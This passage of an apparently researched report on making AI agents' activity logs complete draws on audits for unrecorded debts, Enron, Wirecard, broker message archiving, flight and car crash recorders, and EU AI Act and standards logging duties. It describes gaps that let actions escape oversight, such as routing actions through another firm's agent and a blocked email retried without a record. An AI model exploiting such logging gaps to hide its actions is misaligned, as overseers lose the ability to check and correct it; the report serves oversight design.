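Double-entry bookkeeping doesn't reveal transactions that were never entered. It records every transaction in two accounts, so the books don't balance if an accountant enters only one half. But if the accountant leaves out an invoice entirely, both halves are missing and the books still balance. Similarly, a hash chain still verifies when the harness never recorded an event.

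### A search for an unrecorded debt

Companies that want to look healthy have more reason to leave out debts than sales, so auditors search specifically for missing debts. Suppose the law firm closes its books on 31 December showing €17,000 owed to suppliers: €5,000 to a translation company and €12,000 to a database company. The auditor asks suppliers for statements of what the firm owes them and reads the bank's list of the firm's January payments.

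| Outside document | What it shows | Debt in the firm's books | Unrecorded debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation company's statement | €9,000 owed on 31 December | €5,000 | €4,000, for a December invoice that nobody entered |
| Database company's statement | €15,000 owed on 31 December | €12,000 | None, because the firm paid €3,000 on 30 December and the money arrived on 2 January |
| January payment of €18,000 to an expert witness | The expert did the work in December | Nothing | €18,000 |
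| January payment of €7,000 to the landlord | Rent for January | Nothing | None, because the firm didn't owe it until January |

The firm owed €39,000, of which €22,000 was missing from its books. Two of the four apparent discrepancies had innocent explanations, which the auditor could find only by checking dates.

The largest debt was discovered because the firm later paid it. Payments help auditors find unrecorded debts because a company can delay paying but usually has to pay eventually. Auditors also ask banks to list every account and loan in the company's name, which may reveal a loan that the books omit.

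To find debts missing from the books, it is better for an auditor to write to suppliers the firm bought a lot from, even if the books show that it owes them nothing, because leaving out a debt makes the recorded balance too small. Writing to the suppliers with the largest balances suits the separate task of checking that recorded debts are real.

The auditor would probably have missed the €18,000 if the firm hadn't paid the expert by the time the audit finished and the expert wasn't on the list of suppliers.

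### Enron and the edge of the company

Whether accounts are complete also depends on what counts as part of the company. Enron, a US energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, kept debts out of its accounts by having legally separate entities borrow the money. Accounting practice at the time let a company leave such an entity out if an independent outsider controlled it and had invested at least 3% of its capital, with that money at risk.

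One of these entities, Chewco, bought an investor's share of an Enron partnership for $383 million in 1997, so it needed about $11.5 million of outside money, or 3% of the price. A special committee of Enron's board reported in February 2002 that $6.6 million of this was in cash reserves that protected the bank supplying it. That left only about $4.9 million at risk, or 1.3% of the price, so Chewco failed the test, which meant the partnership failed it too.

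In November 2001, Enron told the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, that it should have included both in its accounts since 1997. Including them, along with a correction for a subsidiary of another entity, added $628 million to the debt Enron had reported for the end of 2000.

Chewco broke the rule, but an entity that followed it could hide debt just as well. Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, concluded that Enron had used six accounting techniques, several of which used separate entities, to report $10.2 billion of debt at the end of 2000 instead of $22.1 billion.

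The search described above could easily miss such debts. A bank's records of a loan to Chewco name Chewco as the borrower, so an auditor who asks the bank what Enron owes won't learn of the loan. In 2003, US standard-setters changed the test for many such entities, basing it on who would bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains.

An operator could similarly keep actions out of its agent's log by having another company's agent take them. If the law firm's agent drafts emails and a contractor's agent sends them, the log of the firm's agent could be complete and contain no sent emails. A logging rule that covered only the operator's own agents would encourage this arrangement. A safer rule would cover every agent and tool that acts on the operator's behalf, whoever runs it.

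### Wirecard and the false confirmations

Wirecard, a German payments company, had the opposite problem. Its books listed money that nobody could find. The company said partner companies processed payments for it and trustees held the proceeds in bank accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. On 22 June 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion of these balances probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later, and in May 2022 a Munich court declared its accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

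Outside confirmations should have caught this, but for years Wirecard's auditor accepted letters confirming the balances from the trustee instead of getting them from the bank. The trustee, based in Singapore, was legally separate from Wirecard, yet its letters were false, and a Singapore court convicted its director in 2025 of falsifying them. The two Philippine banks said in June 2020 that the documents showing Wirecard's balances with them were forged and that Wirecard wasn't their customer.

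Wirecard's accounts failed on existence, meaning whether recorded balances are real, which is the equivalent of occurrence for transactions. A completeness test, which looks for missing records, wouldn't have been the right tool, but it depends on the same kind of outside document. ISA 505, the auditing standard on confirmations, requires auditors to keep control of the process, including choosing whom to ask and sending the request themselves.

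An auditor of the law firm's agent should do the same with the outside mail provider's records. If the firm downloads the delivery log and forwards it, the auditor has a document about outside events that passed through the firm's hands. The auditor should also find the provider's contact details independently, because a request sent to an address supplied by the firm could end up with someone working for it. (That companies pay their own auditors is a separate weakness.)

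### Messages on private phones

Unlike most companies that run agents, US brokers can't choose which messages to keep. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires them to preserve the communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such", including internal ones, for at least three years. The rule also protects the integrity of electronic records by requiring brokers to store them in a form that prevents or logs changes.

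Brokers archived their office email, but many employees also discussed business on their own phones, by text message and on apps such as WhatsApp. The first large penalty came in December 2021, when JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. Traders on one of its desks had exchanged more than 1,000 messages in a WhatsApp group that one of their supervisors had set up. The messages never reached the email archive, so its integrity was unaffected.

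The SEC then investigated dozens of other firms. Finance Magnates reports the penalties up to February 2024, and the law firm Seward & Kissel gives the figure for August 2024.

| Round | Firms | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million |
| 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | 11 | $289 million |
| February 2024 | 16 | Over $81 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million |

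The CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, fined 18 institutions a total of about $1.09 billion between December 2021 and August 2023, and brought more cases in 2024.

In August 2024 the 26 firms admitted the facts and agreed to hire independent consultants to review their policies. FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M* reports that the failures involved supervisors and senior managers, and that missing messages deprived the SEC of evidence in its investigations.

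The SEC's present leadership disagrees, and calls the agency's past cases over failures to preserve such messages a misallocation of resources. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reproduces the SEC's announcement, which lists 95 of these actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022 and says that the cases "identified no direct investor harm". The SEC now intends to concentrate on fraud and on repaying investors' losses.

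That criticism has some merit, since a regulator with limited staff might protect investors better by pursuing fraud than by looking for unsaved texts. But failing to find harm is weak evidence that there was none, because an investigator would look for it in the messages that are missing. Penalizing firms only after someone proves harm would also reward those whose records are too poor to prove it.

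FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, hasn't followed the SEC. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* describes considerable fines over the previous year for missing records, many involving messages sent on unapproved channels. Global Relay sells archiving services, so it has a commercial interest in such news, but Sullivan (2026), in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, draws the same contrast.

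Brokers must still keep messages, but some business isn't archived. The SEC's rule doesn't generally require them to record phone calls, and nobody can archive a conversation in a corridor. A text on a private phone reaches the archive only if the employee uses an approved app or hands the text over.

### When an agent's activity counts as a record

An AI agent at a brokerage might query a price service, draft three orders, discard two and send a message to a client. The message is fairly clearly a business communication, but it is much less clear whether the firm has to keep the query, the discarded orders or messages between its agents.

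The SEC and FINRA had no retention rules written for AI as of August 2026, according to a panel described in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel's lawyers and compliance executives said that existing requirements generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. On that reading, a firm would generally have to keep an AI system's output if it would have had to keep the same work from a person. This gives firms little guidance on steps that a person would have taken without writing anything down.

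In *AI compliance*, a discussion among lawyers and an archiving specialist, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) conclude that whether AI output is a record depends on the circumstances. Output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. They find the question fairly clear for chatbots that talk to customers and much harder for internal agents. Many firms accept the risk of not archiving internal use. Some compromise by keeping this material for longer in the ordinary office system rather than in a tamper-resistant archive.

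A firm can also make matters worse by restricting AI tools too tightly. Diana and colleagues warn that staff may turn to unapproved ones, just as traders turned to WhatsApp. If an employee ran an agent from a personal account, the firm's official agent log would remain intact but would not record what the employee did with that agent.

FINRA has moved towards asking firms to keep agent logs without requiring them to. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms monitoring generative AI may want to store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. For agents, it lists "how to track agent actions and decisions" as something to consider. It also warns that complicated multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace.

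The next edition came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents' "limited auditability" may compound their other risks. It suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, limit agents' access to systems, establish clear authority to shut agents down, and keep agents out of trading and payment systems. The last measure would prevent agents from taking some of the actions that most need a record.

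Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* goes further, recommending that firms capture intermediate tool calls, data requests and decision paths, and treat these logs as records under Rule 17a-4. That would cover the broker agent's discarded orders. But this is a law firm's advice, and a broker that ignored it wouldn't automatically be breaking the rule.

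Guda and colleagues point out that US banking regulators explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI from the April 2026 version of their main guidance on models. The regulators called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and left them to banks' general risk management. Lenders' duty to explain credit refusals is firmer because it applies whatever technology produced the decision. That duty still stands, although in May 2025 a US regulator withdrew its guidance on credit refusals involving AI.

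### What people report when someone else reports too

Under all of these rules, the firm writes and holds its own records. Tax authorities often have a better arrangement, because employers report the wages they pay and banks report the interest they pay. A Danish experiment measured how much difference this reporting makes.

For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority on a random sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited about half of them, whether or not their tax returns looked suspicious, and did not audit the other half. Random selection let the researchers estimate how common evasion was in the population. Ordinary audits can't show this because they target suspicious returns.

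The audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that a third party had also reported. For income that only the taxpayer reported, the share was roughly 40%. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall rate was low:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.3%

Kleven and colleagues found that the kind of income a person had explained evasion better than social and economic characteristics did. This is evidence against the explanation that people who earn self-reported income are simply less honest. They do differ from other earners, since many of them run their own businesses, while most third-party-reported income is wages and benefits.

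A second stage of the experiment supports this. The next year, before employees filed their returns, the authority sent a random selection of them letters saying it would or might audit them. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no detectable effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to deter.

These rates include only detected evasion. The true rate for self-reported income is probably higher, because even a thorough audit can miss cash. The 0.3% also applies only to income that a third party reported. If an employer pays part of a wage in cash and doesn't report that part, it is in effect self-reported.

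The Danish arrangement has two features that a second record of an agent's actions might lack. First, taxpayers knew that the authority already had the figures, because it printed them on their tax returns. A mail provider's log would deter the law firm much less if no auditor ever asked for it. Second, employers usually gain from reporting wages, because they can deduct them from taxable profit, and a counterparty that gains from an omission is a less reliable source.

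### Reconciling an agent's log with other people's records

A completeness test applied to agents would start with a counterparty's records and look for matching entries in the operator's log. Its coverage would depend on what the agent does.

| Agent's action | Outside party that may have a record |
|---|---|
| Pays an invoice | The bank and the supplier |
| Sends an email through an outside mail service | The mail service and the recipient |
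| Queries an outside database | The database's owner |
| Reads a file on the firm's own server | None |
| Drafts an email that the policy check blocks | None, except perhaps the model's provider |
| Passes a task to another of the firm's agents | None, except perhaps the model's provider |

Payments are the easiest case to check because banks keep records for their own purposes and customers dispute errors. If an agent's log shows 57 payments in a month and the bank statement for the account it uses shows 60, the auditor has three payments to explain. Timing could explain some of them, as with the database company's €3,000. An employee may have made others from the same account.

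The auditor shouldn't use the agent's log to decide whom to ask. If the log omits every email to a particular journalist, writing to everyone named in it won't reveal them. It would be better to start from the mail service's full list of recipients, or to ask some outsiders who, according to the log, never heard from the agent. For the same reason, a financial auditor might write to a supplier even when the books show no debt to it.

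Later events can help reveal an agent's actions, as payments help auditors find debts. A reply, a refund or a complaint in January may show that the agent acted in December. The outside lawyer's complaint about the law firm's email is one example. But an auditor who waits only a few weeks will miss complaints that take months, and many recipients never reply.

Actions inside the firm may leave no outside record to reconcile with the operator's log. If an agent opens the wrong client's file, this creates no debt for anyone to collect, and the client has no statement to send the auditor. The operator's log can't prove that this never happened, for the reasons given earlier. Even where a counterparty exists, it may keep no record or refuse to share it. A journalist who received a leaked document from the agent would have excellent evidence of the leak but might not want to hand it over.

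## Crash recorders in aircraft and automated cars

An airline owns its flight recorders, just as an operator controls its agent's log. But the airline has little control over what they record, because the law sets those requirements before the aircraft flies. Carmakers have much more freedom to choose what their cars record, and the crash data they hold has led to several disputes.

### A list fixed by law

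Large commercial aircraft carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 parameters for the flight data recorder. Turbine-powered airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record at least the first 88. These include whether the autopilot is on, the position of the flaps and how hard the pilots are pushing the controls. The flight data recorder has to run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll.

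The law also sets how often and how accurately each measurement must be recorded. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012) requires a recorder to sample vertical acceleration eight times a second but landing gear position only once every four seconds. Heading must be accurate to within two degrees, and the timing of all the data must agree to within one second. An inspector can therefore find a missing or inaccurate field before an accident.

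Even this list leaves out cockpit video. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has long wanted cameras in cockpits. According to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has not required them, citing privacy, security and cost.

### Who takes the recorder

The recorders sit in the part of the aircraft most likely to survive a crash, usually the tail. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* lists their survival limits as an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, 30 minutes of fire at 1,100°C, and water 20,000 feet deep.

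The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires the airline to preserve the recorders and all related records after an accident until the NTSB takes custody. From then on, only people authorised by the NTSB's lead investigator may access them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to and release of wreckage, records, mail, and cargo* (2017).

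The NTSB takes the recorders to its headquarters in Washington and extracts the data itself. A committee then listens to the cockpit audio and writes a transcript. The committee usually includes representatives of the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, the pilots' union and the FAA. These parties often have reason to prefer different explanations of an accident, so none of them could easily slant the transcript without the others noticing.

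### The Alaska Airlines recording

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Both recorders were undamaged. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the flight data recorder contained about 68 hours of data, including the accident flight, but the voice recorder contained nothing from that flight.

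The voice recorder kept the most recent two hours of sound and ran for as long as the aircraft had power. The panel came off at 17:12, so the recorder would erase the sound of that moment at about 19:12. The airline's manual told pilots to stop the recorders by pulling their circuit breakers as soon as possible after an accident, but nobody did. When maintenance staff reached the aircraft, the earliest remaining sound was from 18:31, more than an hour after landing.

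The NTSB still established why the panel had come off, but it couldn't determine whether the noise alone had repeatedly kept the captain and a flight attendant from reaching each other over the intercom. Knowing this might have led to changes in equipment, procedures or training.

A second record was missing in the same accident because nobody had created it. At Boeing's factory, workers had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, and someone later closed it without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have specified the inspections needed afterwards. None of the staff said they knew who had opened the panel. Compliance problems with the instructions for these records went back at least ten years.

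The aircraft's sensors recorded automatically, while the factory relied on a person to start a record. Agent logs have the factory's weakness wherever a developer has to add logging to a custom tool by hand.

### The 25-hour requirement

The NTSB recommended 25-hour voice recorders in 2018. By June 2025, lost recordings had hampered more than 20 of its investigations since then. The European Union has required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built since 2021. Congress followed in May 2024, and the FAA issued its rule in February 2026. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives these dates:

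| Aircraft | When the 25-hour requirement applies |
|---|---|
| New aircraft used by airlines, or designed for airlines with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft that must have a voice recorder, weighing at least 27,000 kg and with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter new aircraft outside airline service that must have a voice recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
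| Existing aircraft used by airlines, or designed for airlines with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

The Alaska Airlines aircraft is in the last group, so it could legally fly with a two-hour recorder for more than six years after the accident.

Cost doesn't explain the delay for new aircraft. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. For an existing aircraft, the equipment to replace the recorder costs about $25,000 or more.

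Many of the objections concerned privacy. Pilots and their unions feared that employers or prosecutors would use the longer recordings against them, and some warned that crews would speak less openly. The FAA replied that it is not allowed to use the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate. But it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets the recorder back. Employees may be just as wary of a log of their conversations with an AI agent.

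### What a car has to record

US law doesn't require cars to have a crash recorder. The rule known as Part 563 applies only to light vehicles whose makers choose to install one. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that complies with Part 563.

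Part 563 requires 15 data elements, including the car's speed, the throttle, whether the brake was on, and the change in speed during the impact. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data elements* requires the recorder to sample this last element 100 times a second. The data must survive standard crash tests, and the carmaker must make a download tool commercially available. None of the 15 elements shows whether a driver-assistance system was steering.

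Recorders are still required to cover the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 139 metres in that time. A study for NHTSA found that a five-second window missed the start of evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road.

The 2024 rule extends the window to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, for a total of about 200 readings instead of 10. It was due to apply from September 2027, but after carmakers objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the start to September 2028. A quarter of each large maker's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from that date, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have longer.

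NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but carmakers said the original date would force expensive redesigns of existing models. Their trade association warned that some might disable the recorders until they could comply. NHTSA took the warning seriously because a car without a working recorder does not have to meet Part 563. When a rule applies only to those who choose to record, they can avoid it by not recording. A duty to disclose existing logs can similarly discourage AI operators from keeping any.

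### Recording who was driving

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, deals with a question that Part 563 leaves open. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed on suitable roads without constant supervision by the driver. Each car with such a system must have a separate recorder that stores events including:

- when the system switched on or off, and how the driver switched it off or overrode it
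- when it asked the driver to take over, and why
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop because the driver hadn't taken over
- a detected collision or a serious failure

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and the recorder must also identify the software version. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The data must remain retrievable after a crash of a specified severity, even without the car's main power supply.

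This recorder can show whether the system or the driver was in control, but not what the cameras captured or why the software acted as it did. Investigators need the crash recorder for speed and braking, and the carmaker's data for most of the rest.

| | Aircraft flight data recorder (US) | Car crash recorder (US) | Lane-keeping recorder (UN Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, on airliners | No | Yes, on cars with the system |
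| What does it record? | At least 88 parameters on newer airliners, throughout the flight | 15 elements around a crash | Events such as switching on and off |
| Does it show whether automation was on? | Yes | Not as a required element | Yes |
| Who controls access after a crash? | The NTSB | The car's owner or lessee, with legal exceptions | Depends on national law |

In 2026, the vehicle technology group of IEEE, an engineering association, asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for recorders of this kind. NHTSA declined, saying the request was outside the scope of its rule. The agency is helping to develop a global regulation on automated driving that may require such recorders. If it voted for that requirement, it would have to consider US rules.

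### Crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed

Many cars also send data to their makers, often much more than Part 563 requires. An investigator then depends on the maker to notice a crash and hand over the data, even though the maker's own product may be under investigation.

Missing data hampered NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which closed in April 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, partly because some had too little data. In its closing report, it said that gaps in Tesla's telemetry made the true crash rate with Autopilot engaged uncertain. Tesla was unaware of some of these crashes, including severe ones. A car could report a crash only if it had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and Tesla received data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only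 about 18% of police-reported crashes.

This matters for safety statistics as well as individual cases. If a company compared only its crashes in which an airbag deployed with all the crashes that police record nationally, its cars would look much safer than they were.

NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's controls had not kept drivers engaged enough. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add controls and alerts. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

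### Reporting crashes to the regulator

Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gives companies five days from learning of a serious crash to report it. Serious crashes include those in which someone died or went to hospital, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed.

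For automated driving systems, which don't need a human driver's supervision, a crash also counts if a vehicle had to be towed. The amendment dropped towing as a sufficient reason to report a driver-assistance crash. Companies report less serious automated-driving crashes monthly if property damage exceeds $1,000.

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some companies learn of crashes through telemetry, others mainly from owners, police or lawsuits. NHTSA therefore warns that a maker with better telemetry may report more crashes simply because it detects more. A car's crash recorder may not show whether the assistance system was on in the 30 seconds before a crash that the order covers, because it has only a five-second window and need not record the system's status.

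In an invented example, two carmakers each have 200 reportable crashes. The first detects 90% through telemetry and reports 180. The second learns of 15% from owners and reports 30, so the first appears six times as dangerous. Even if the second maker's cars had twice as many crashes, it would report only 60. The reports also lack the distance driven with each system on, so they can't show which system crashes more often per kilometre.

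Good telemetry doesn't guarantee prompt reports either. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported many crashes months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The car's data and video recorded the dragging, but Cruise's initial written report to NHTSA left it out.

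Accounts differ on what Cruise told regulators in meetings. California's motor vehicle department, which suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, said Cruise hadn't initially disclosed the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the video but hadn't mentioned the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators.

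In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its written report. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. Better recording wouldn't have prevented the false report, because NHTSA was relying on the company's description of data that the company held. In aircraft investigations, the NTSB extracts the flight data itself.

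### The disputed data in Benavides

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and was pressing the accelerator.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a detailed file of video and other data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla said for a long time that it didn't have this data. An expert for the victims then recovered traces from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received the file, and the company located it.

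The victims' lawyers alleged that Tesla had deliberately hidden the evidence. Tesla denied this, and its lawyer described the company's handling of the data as clumsy. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so it didn't establish that Tesla had hidden the data. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

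Whatever Tesla's intentions, the design made the victims depend on their opponent for the best evidence. A car that kept its own copy would have given both sides something to examine. The same applies to an agent that sends its detailed logs to a provider and keeps only a summary for the operator, or the other way round. (Courts can also penalise a party that loses or destroys evidence, a subject for a later section.)

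### What aviation has that agents lack

The airline owns the flight recorder and holds it until the NTSB arrives, so it isn't an independent record in the sense used here. It is still trustworthy for several reasons, but few of them apply to AI agents.

An airline can't quietly change the fields its flight recorder is required by law to capture, and the recorder is separate from the systems it monitors. An agent's log usually has neither safeguard. Legislators could copy the list of required fields more easily than the separation, but "approval" can mean a click in one firm and a signed permission in another, while altitude means the same thing in every aircraft.

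Custody would require an independent body as well as a list. The NTSB has legal authority to take the recorders, specialists to read them and no product of its own to defend. No comparable body routinely collects an agent's logs after an incident, so an operator can describe the records instead of handing them over, as Cruise did.

Investigators can also check a flight recorder's data against the wreckage and air traffic control's recordings, whereas many of an agent's actions leave no outside trace.

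The hardest condition to reproduce is that everyone soon knows when an airliner has crashed, so investigators know that a record should exist and when to secure it. Even so, Alaska Airlines missed a deadline of about two hours to secure the recording after an accident that the whole crew had noticed. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed for months, so 25 hours of logs would rarely be enough.

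## Minimum logging requirements for AI agents

US law lists what an airliner's flight recorder must capture, but most operators of AI agents have no such list. A minimum schema, or list of required events and fields, would give them one. The EU AI Act partly does this, but it lists specific fields for only one kind of AI system.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, it gives only the purposes of the records. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, paragraph 2 requires systems to be able to record events relevant for:

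- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially
- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market
- the operator's monitoring of the system in use

Paragraph 3 is much more specific, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. At a minimum, the log must contain:

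- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

An inspector can check a face-recognition log against this list in minutes. The log of an agent that ranks job applicants is harder to judge, because the provider and the inspector may disagree about which events are relevant for monitoring.

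Even the specific list requires logging input data only for searches that produced a match, so a person the system scanned but didn't match may not appear in the log. That protects passers-by, but it also means nobody could use such a log to find a wanted person the system had missed.

Article 12 concerns what a system can record, so it mainly binds the provider. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the Act's nearest term for operators. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control and set a minimum of six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months would have covered the eleven weeks before Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but not a complaint that arrived after seven months.

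An operator probably can't avoid the Act's duty to keep logs by switching logging off so that there are none to keep. Article 26 also requires operators to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect and store the logs. If the instructions present logging as optional, the operator's duty to keep logging on is much weaker.

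None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

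### Agents outside the Act's logging duties

The law firm's email agent is probably not a high-risk system. Annex III lists AI that helps courts research and apply the law, but not AI that sends a law firm's documents. Most agents that write code, book travel or answer customers' questions would fall outside it too. Lewis Silkin points out that not every AI system is high-risk even in the sectors Annex III covers, such as employment and education.

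Whether an agent is classified as high-risk depends on how it is used, not on how capable it is. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the Article 12 duties itself.

High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, which sells AI governance software. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Agents change often, so their exemption may not last long if regulators treat a new model or tool as a significant change.

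A person who runs an agent for private purposes has no duty to keep its logs either, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page).

### Two logging standards

Two technical standards may eventually explain how to comply with Article 12: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

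Neither standard was final in June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) described the international one as a final draft and the European one as out for enquiry, a round of comments from national standards bodies. Both were still awaiting approval in late September, according to Zhao and colleagues. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave companies about six months to adapt before the first duties apply.

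ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the international draft that went out for a vote in November 2025, requires companies to consider risk when they choose which events to detect and log. Companies must explain and justify their criteria in their technical documentation. The draft doesn't give them a fixed list of events, but it does name triggers for logging, including software errors, users' requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, and interventions by human overseers.

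*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, shows that the required information is mostly about errors: error codes, severity, retry attempts, fallbacks and escalation. Logs must also contain details such as timestamps and component identifiers. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the standard doesn't impose a schema. The law firm's blocked email shows a weakness of focusing on errors. A policy check that works as intended is not a software error, so a harness that followed the error rules closely might still not record the block or the retry.

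The European draft defines an event more broadly, to include an expected change that does not occur, so an email sent without the expected approval could count. But most of the draft's examples are changes in sensor readings, computing resources, accuracy and data quality, and none is an agent's call to a tool.

CEN also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a company that interpreted the draft's integrity requirements as requiring hash chains might overlook completeness.

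The European draft's retention rule may be more useful than a fixed period. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For a leak of client data, that could be much longer than six months.

### The fields in two internet drafts

Two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, are closer to a minimum schema for agents.

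The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) first proposed it in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and an IETF working group has since adopted it. The July 2026 text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), lists seven items that audit records must contain. The other proposal, *Agent Audit Trail*, has a single author, Sharif (2026). It describes a general log format with twelve mandatory fields, plus further fields for each type of action.

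| Information | AIMS | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent | Authenticated identifier | Identifier and software version |
| On whose behalf | User or system, when there is one | No mandatory field |
| When, and as part of what | Time and a request identifier | Time, session, record and previous record |
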